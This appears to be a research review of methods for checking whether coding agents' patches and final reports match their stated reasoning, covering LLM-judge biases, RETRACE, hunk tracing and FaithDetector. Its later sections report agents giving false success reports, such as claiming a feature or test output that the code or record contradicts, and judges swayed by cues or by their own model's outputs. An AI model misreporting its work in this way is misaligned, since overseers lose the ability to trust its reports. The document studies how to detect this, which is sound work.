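A judge of consistency has to read what the agent wrote, and a confident explanation might sway it. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the agent's reasoning from their judge because earlier work had found that such reasoning could influence verdicts.

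Li tested whether an agent's closing message changes how often language-model judges accept its failing patches. The judges saw patches from 21 agents either alone, with the agent's own closing message, or with a message the same agent had written about a different task. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failing patches accepted by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points. None of the changes was statistically significant, so this kind of message is unlikely to have a large average effect.

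In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that judges were much easier to influence. They asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code and included a cue unrelated to quality in the prompt, such as an appeal to authority. The cues raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it, sometimes drastically, when they favoured the wrong one. When a GPT-based judge compared generated tests, distracting text cut its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

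The two results are compatible because the studies used different setups. Zhao and colleagues' prompts often pushed the judge toward a particular answer, two of their judges were small models, and the judges compared short pieces of code. Li added ordinary messages to repository patches. No judge in either study had to decide whether an explanation fits a patch, and wording could affect that decision more. A test could present the same diagnosis in a confident and a hesitant tone and check whether the verdict on the patch changes.

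Judges may also favour patches written by their own model or a closely related one. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used the unit tests for programming exercises as rubric items. Judges had to say whether a program would pass each test, so their verdicts could be checked objectively. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it passed if GPT-5 had written the program as it was if an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest Qwen model showed no such preference. GPT-5's ratio is less worrying than it sounds because 97% of its verdicts were right. In a separate test of instruction following, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

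It is unclear whether judges also favour their own model family when they assess repository patches. Li looked for this favouritism among judges of web agents and found mixed results, including a Llama judge that was harsher on Llama's failures than on other agents'. Until someone measures it on patches, it seems wise to choose a judge from a different family than the agent.

### Scoring a patch against the stated cause

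Sherry Shi and colleagues' rubric contains the true cause of the bug, or at least the developers' view of it. The judge therefore scores the patch against that cause, so its labels have the same limit as the human raters' labels.

A rubric for the agent's own account would replace the root cause with the agent's last diagnosis, copied word for word. Its requirements would follow only from that diagnosis and describe what would have to change in the code if the stated cause were real and the patch removed it. The rubric would not include requirements about style, patch size or passing tests. As already suggested for human raters, the rubric would be written without sight of the patch, and the judge would have access to the repository but not to a reference patch or test results, and could answer "too vague to judge". The judge should also be able to run code, which would help it recognize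 edits that have no effect.

If an agent blames the cache lifetime, the rubric might require only that pages leave the cache sooner than before. A patch that shortens the lifetime would then count as consistent, though it is invalid under the original rubric. A correct repair of make_key, which is valid under the original rubric, would count as inconsistent.

The rewritten rubric would take more work to prepare because diagnoses vary from run to run, so a study with 20 runs per bug might need 20 rubrics instead of one. Skipping the human review would save time, but unedited drafts performed poorly in Sherry Shi and colleagues' tests. A draft based on the diagnosis couldn't copy the reference patch too closely, but it could still add unnecessary requirements or misinterpret the diagnosis. A judge model that has memorized the developers' fix might also score the patch against that fix instead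 of the diagnosis.

No published study appears to have measured how well a judge with this kind of rubric agrees with people. The kappa of 0.75 doesn't apply here because it was measured on a different question, with carefully edited rubrics.

The closest measurement is *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which asked six open-weight models whether a commit message, the note programmers attach to a change, matched the code in the change. A model created the mismatches by altering true messages, for example by naming the wrong file or stating a different purpose. On average, the six models caught 86% of the mismatched messages but also flagged 36% of the matching ones. They were best at detecting wrong components, file paths and types of operation, and less accurate when only the stated purpose was wrong. A wrong purpose is the mismatch most like a patch that doesn't act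 on its diagnosis.

If 10% of patches were mismatched, only about one in five patches flagged by a judge with those error rates would actually be mismatched. Newer models with access to the repository may do much better, but altered commit messages may be easier to spot than a well-written diagnosis attached to a patch like Patch 2.

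## Language models that compare the agent's reasoning with its patch

Using rubrics to judge patches against agents' own diagnoses would mean writing a new rubric for nearly every run. RETRACE, the tool described in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, needs no rubric, tests or reference patch. A language model reconstructs the agent's reasoning from the trajectory, separately works out what problem the patch solves, and looks for disagreements between the two.

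### How RETRACE works

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Forward pass.** The model reads the bug report and the trajectory, but not the patch. It writes down the evidence the agent relied on, the reasoning that leads from the report to a repair, and the intended repair. It leaves out hypotheses that the agent abandoned.
2. **Backward pass.** The model reads the patch and the context in which the agent wrote it, but not the bug report. It describes the problem that the patch appears to solve. If the agent's stated intention conflicts with the code, the model goes by the code.
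3. **Comparison with the report.** The model compares this description with the real bug report and answers Same, Partial or Different. It also lists what the patch leaves out or gets wrong.
4. **Comparison with the reasoning.** The model checks whether the patch carries out the intended repair and whether the evidence supports that repair. It assigns any discrepancy to the reasoning, the implementation or both.
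5. **Decision.** RETRACE submits the patch or tells the agent to revise the patch, revisit its reasoning, or do both. The agent receives an ordered list of changes and continues working. The backward pass and the comparisons then run again, until RETRACE accepts the patch or the limit on revisions is reached.

Step 4 is the consistency check. Step 3 asks something else, namely whether the patch addresses the reported problem.

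### RETRACE on the cache bug

Patch 1 makes the home page skip the cache, although the agent had correctly written that make_key leaves out the user's language. RETRACE might handle it like this:

| Step | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | make_key uses only the address, so visitors with different languages share a stored page. The intended repair is to add the language to the key. |
| Backward pass | The home page comes from the cache when the site should build it for each visitor. |
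| Comparison with the report | Same or Partial |
| Comparison with the reasoning | The key is unchanged, and other pages still share stored copies. The discrepancy is in the implementation. |
| Decision | Revise the patch |

The bug report mentions only the home page, so the comparison with the report could easily come out as Same. A symptom fix that covers exactly what was reported can pass that step, and only the comparison with the reasoning would then expose it.

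The outcome also depends on what the agent wrote just before the edit. If it wrote that the home page should not come from the cache, the forward pass might treat this as the intended repair, which Patch 1 fully implements. A careful model would detect that this repair doesn't follow from the diagnosis, and would attribute the error to the reasoning instead of the implementation. Anyone using RETRACE to count mismatches would therefore have to check both labels.

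Patch 2 would be harder. Hunk A looks like the intended repair, and RETRACE doesn't run any code to see whether it works. The model would have to work out that the language is still empty when the site calls make_key. If the agent never opened the code that makes this call, the trajectory may not contain the evidence.

### Why each pass sees only part of the record

The forward pass leaves out the patch because the model could otherwise use the finished code to fill gaps in the agent's reasoning. The backward pass leaves out the bug report because the model may otherwise infer the patch's purpose from the report instead of the code.

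A model can accept a false reason for a change when the message correctly describes what the code does. In their test of commit messages, Zhang and colleagues used a commit from the database Apache Doris that removed a piece of debugging code because it could cause a bug. The altered message gave improved monitoring as the reason. The model gpt-oss-20B accepted this message with all four prompts, because the code did remove what the message described. The model might have done better if it had to state the purpose of the change before reading the message, but the study didn't test this.

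False purposes were generally hard to catch. With a plain prompt, the three most accurate models caught 50% to 67% of them. The paper reports that, overall, 86% of mismatched messages were caught and 36% of matching ones were wrongly flagged, but it appears to have swapped the two classes. Its breakdown by type of mismatch adds up to 64% caught, which would mean that 14% of matching messages were wrongly flagged. If 10% of patches were mismatched, about one in three flags from such a judge would then be right, rather than the one in five that the published figures imply.

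It is unclear how well RETRACE hides the bug report from its backward pass. Agents often repeat the report in their reasoning, search terms and test names. The backward pass is supposed to exclude these restatements, but the paper doesn't explain how. According to its cost analysis, all the stages share the issue description as input. This may be loose wording, but if it is literally true, the backward pass receives the bug report directly.

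RETRACE uses the same model as the agent, so if that model misreads how a function works, it may misread it again in every checking pass. Hiding parts of the record can't correct this kind of error. The RETRACE paper suggests using a different model as the checker.

### Effect on repairs

The researchers compared RETRACE with the agent alone and with Self-Refine, an ordinary self-review method in which the model checks its patch against the bug report and revises it up to three times. The 500 tasks make up all of SWE-bench Verified, and the 120 tasks are a random sample of them.

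| Agent framework and model | Tasks | Agent alone | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5 mini | 500 | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 500 | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 120 | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 120 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

RETRACE did best in all four settings. In mini-swe-agent, self-review slightly lowered pass@1 with both models, so RETRACE's gains there probably don't come from review alone. But with GPT-5 mini in OpenHands, self-review gained 19 tasks and RETRACE gained 23.

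The researchers also tested each pass separately, using GPT-5 mini in mini-swe-agent on the same 120 tasks. The agent resolved 50.0% of the tasks with neither pass, 56.7% with either one, and 60.8% with the full method. They conclude that the passes catch different errors and work best together.

The evidence for this is weak because each setting ran only once. The full method resolved seven tasks that neither pass resolved alone, but it missed eight that at least one of them resolved. With that many results changing between versions, its lead of five tasks over either pass could be due to chance.

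### What the repair rates leave unknown

The higher repair rates show that the feedback helps, but they don't measure how often it is right. The paper reports no precision or recall for the Same, Partial and Different verdicts, or for assigning discrepancies to the reasoning or the implementation. The researchers write that the diagnosis "does not claim to recover the true cause of failure".

Feedback can help even when it is often wrong. GPT-5 solved more tasks when Kim and colleagues confirmed files as relevant, although the developers had changed only about half of those files. Feedback that raises the total number of solved tasks can still harm some of them, for example when a false alarm leads the agent to break a working patch. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judge that correct code violates its requirements. It also warns that more elaborate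 prompts can make models more critical of correct code, which may affect RETRACE because it asks its model for discrepancies, explanations and a revision plan.

It is also unclear when the forward pass happens. According to the description of the method, RETRACE starts after the agent has produced a patch, but according to the discussion of the results, the forward pass reorganizes the context before the agent produces the patch. With MiniMax M2.5, RETRACE used 78,000 input tokens per task and the agent alone used 123,300, which is hard to explain if RETRACE always starts from a complete ordinary run. If the forward pass did come first, some of its benefit may come from better planning rather than from detecting a mismatch.

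Pass@1 would be the wrong measure of consistency because a patch that RETRACE revises to match a false diagnosis still fails. To measure the accuracy of the consistency check, researchers could save its result for each agent's first, unrevised patch and compare a sample of these results with human labels.

### Tracing hunks back and conclusions forward

RETRACE judges the patch as a whole. Wang and colleagues propose a finer comparison, which they haven't built, to catch defects that can't be traced to a false claim. It works in two directions:

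- **From each hunk back to the reasoning that motivates it.** A hunk with no such reasoning is an undisclosed edit.
- **From each conclusion forward to the patch.** This exposes conclusions that the patch contradicts or leaves out.

Suppose the agent diagnosed the key correctly and later decided to keep the home page out of the cache. Tracing would give these results for the two patches:

| | Hunks traced back | Conclusions traced forward |
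|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | The edit to the home view follows from the later decision. | Nothing in the patch changes the key, so the diagnosis is flagged. |
| Patch 2 | Hunk A follows from the diagnosis, and hunks B and D from the later decision. Hunk C has no stated reason and is flagged. | The diagnosis leads to hunk A, so it seems to have been carried out. |

Forward tracing catches Patch 1. On Patch 2, tracing in both directions flags only hunk C, a harmless rewording of a log message, and misses the useless hunk A. A link between a conclusion and a hunk doesn't show that the hunk achieves what the agent concluded. Removing hunks and rerunning the test would show that the test needs B and D to pass, and these trace back to the later decision instead of the diagnosis.

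Forward tracing would also need a list of statements that includes the agent's plans, which Wang and colleagues did not extract. The list should exclude conclusions that the agent later gave up for good reason, or every change of mind would look like an omission.

Part of the backward direction already works without a language model. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* replayed the agent's edits to trace blocks of code to the steps that last changed them. The replay reproduced the submitted patch exactly for 96.7% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified. On the longer tasks of DeepSWE, the method couldn't find the responsible step for 14.9% of the blocks of changed lines. Edits made through shell commands are one difficulty, because the log may not show exactly what they changed.

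The reasoning just before a step is the natural place to look for why the agent made a change. Checking every step that changed a block of code would be safer than checking only the last one, which may just have corrected a typo in code the agent wrote much earlier.

Deciding whether a piece of reasoning motivates a hunk still takes judgment, and no published study seems to have measured how well models do this. In the closest test, from the same study, models had to justify each hunk of a finished patch, and they missed most of the unneeded code. Of the blocks they dropped, 65.7% were unneeded, and kappa between their choices and the results of removing the blocks was only 0.39.

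That test was also easier to pass than tracing would be, because a model can invent a justification after the fact. For hunk A, it would write that the key needs the language. Tracing would require it to find the reason in the record of the run.

### Checking the agent's final report

Yang and colleagues make a similar comparison, between an agent's final report and what the agent did. Their tool, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to split the report into checkable claims and compare each one with the trajectory that preceded the report. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and cites its evidence. Its instructions draw on the researchers' list of common problems, such as presenting an edit as proof that a feature works.

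They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, against the same model with a plain request to find unfaithful claims:

| | Flagged claims that were unfaithful | Unfaithful claims that were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Plain request | 78.8% | 59.7% |

In one report, the agent said it had built a list with infinite scroll, but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this mismatch, which the plain request missed. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent never confirmed that the file existed, even though the command normally creates it.

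The published rates imply that FaithDetector flagged about 2% of the faithful claims. If a consistency checker had the same error rates and 10% of patches were mismatched, about four in five of the patches it flagged would be mismatched. But the test may overstate FaithDetector's accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors that FaithDetector makes, and they measured recall only on claims they had extracted and labelled.

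A report can also be faithful when the patch is inconsistent with the stated root cause. For example, if the agent submits Patch 1 and reports that the home page now skips the cache, the report is accurate.

Some false reports can be detected without a language model. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for two test cases, but the submitted file differed from every version it had run. A script could find this by comparing the file's final contents with its contents at each test run. All nine unsupported reports in that part of the study claimed that the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure, so it makes sense to check claims of success first.

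*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) also includes the plan the agent stated beforehand. It compares the plan with the agent's final report and action log by translating all three into six types of action. This makes many runs easy to compare, but the categories are probably too coarse to capture a diagnosis. For example, adding the language to the cache key and removing the home page from the cache both count as edits.

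*PatchGuru* (2026) describes a tool that runs the code instead of relying on a model's verdict. A model reads a pull request's description and discussion and writes assertions about how the program's behaviour should change. The tool then runs the old and new versions and reports any inconsistency, along with a program that reproduces it. The same approach could turn an agent's diagnosis into assertions about its patch.

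The tool would probably still miss hunk A in its current form. It handles only pull requests that change a single function, and a version of the patch with just hunk A would meet that requirement. But a program that called make_key directly would accept the edit, as the flawed test for the cache bug did.
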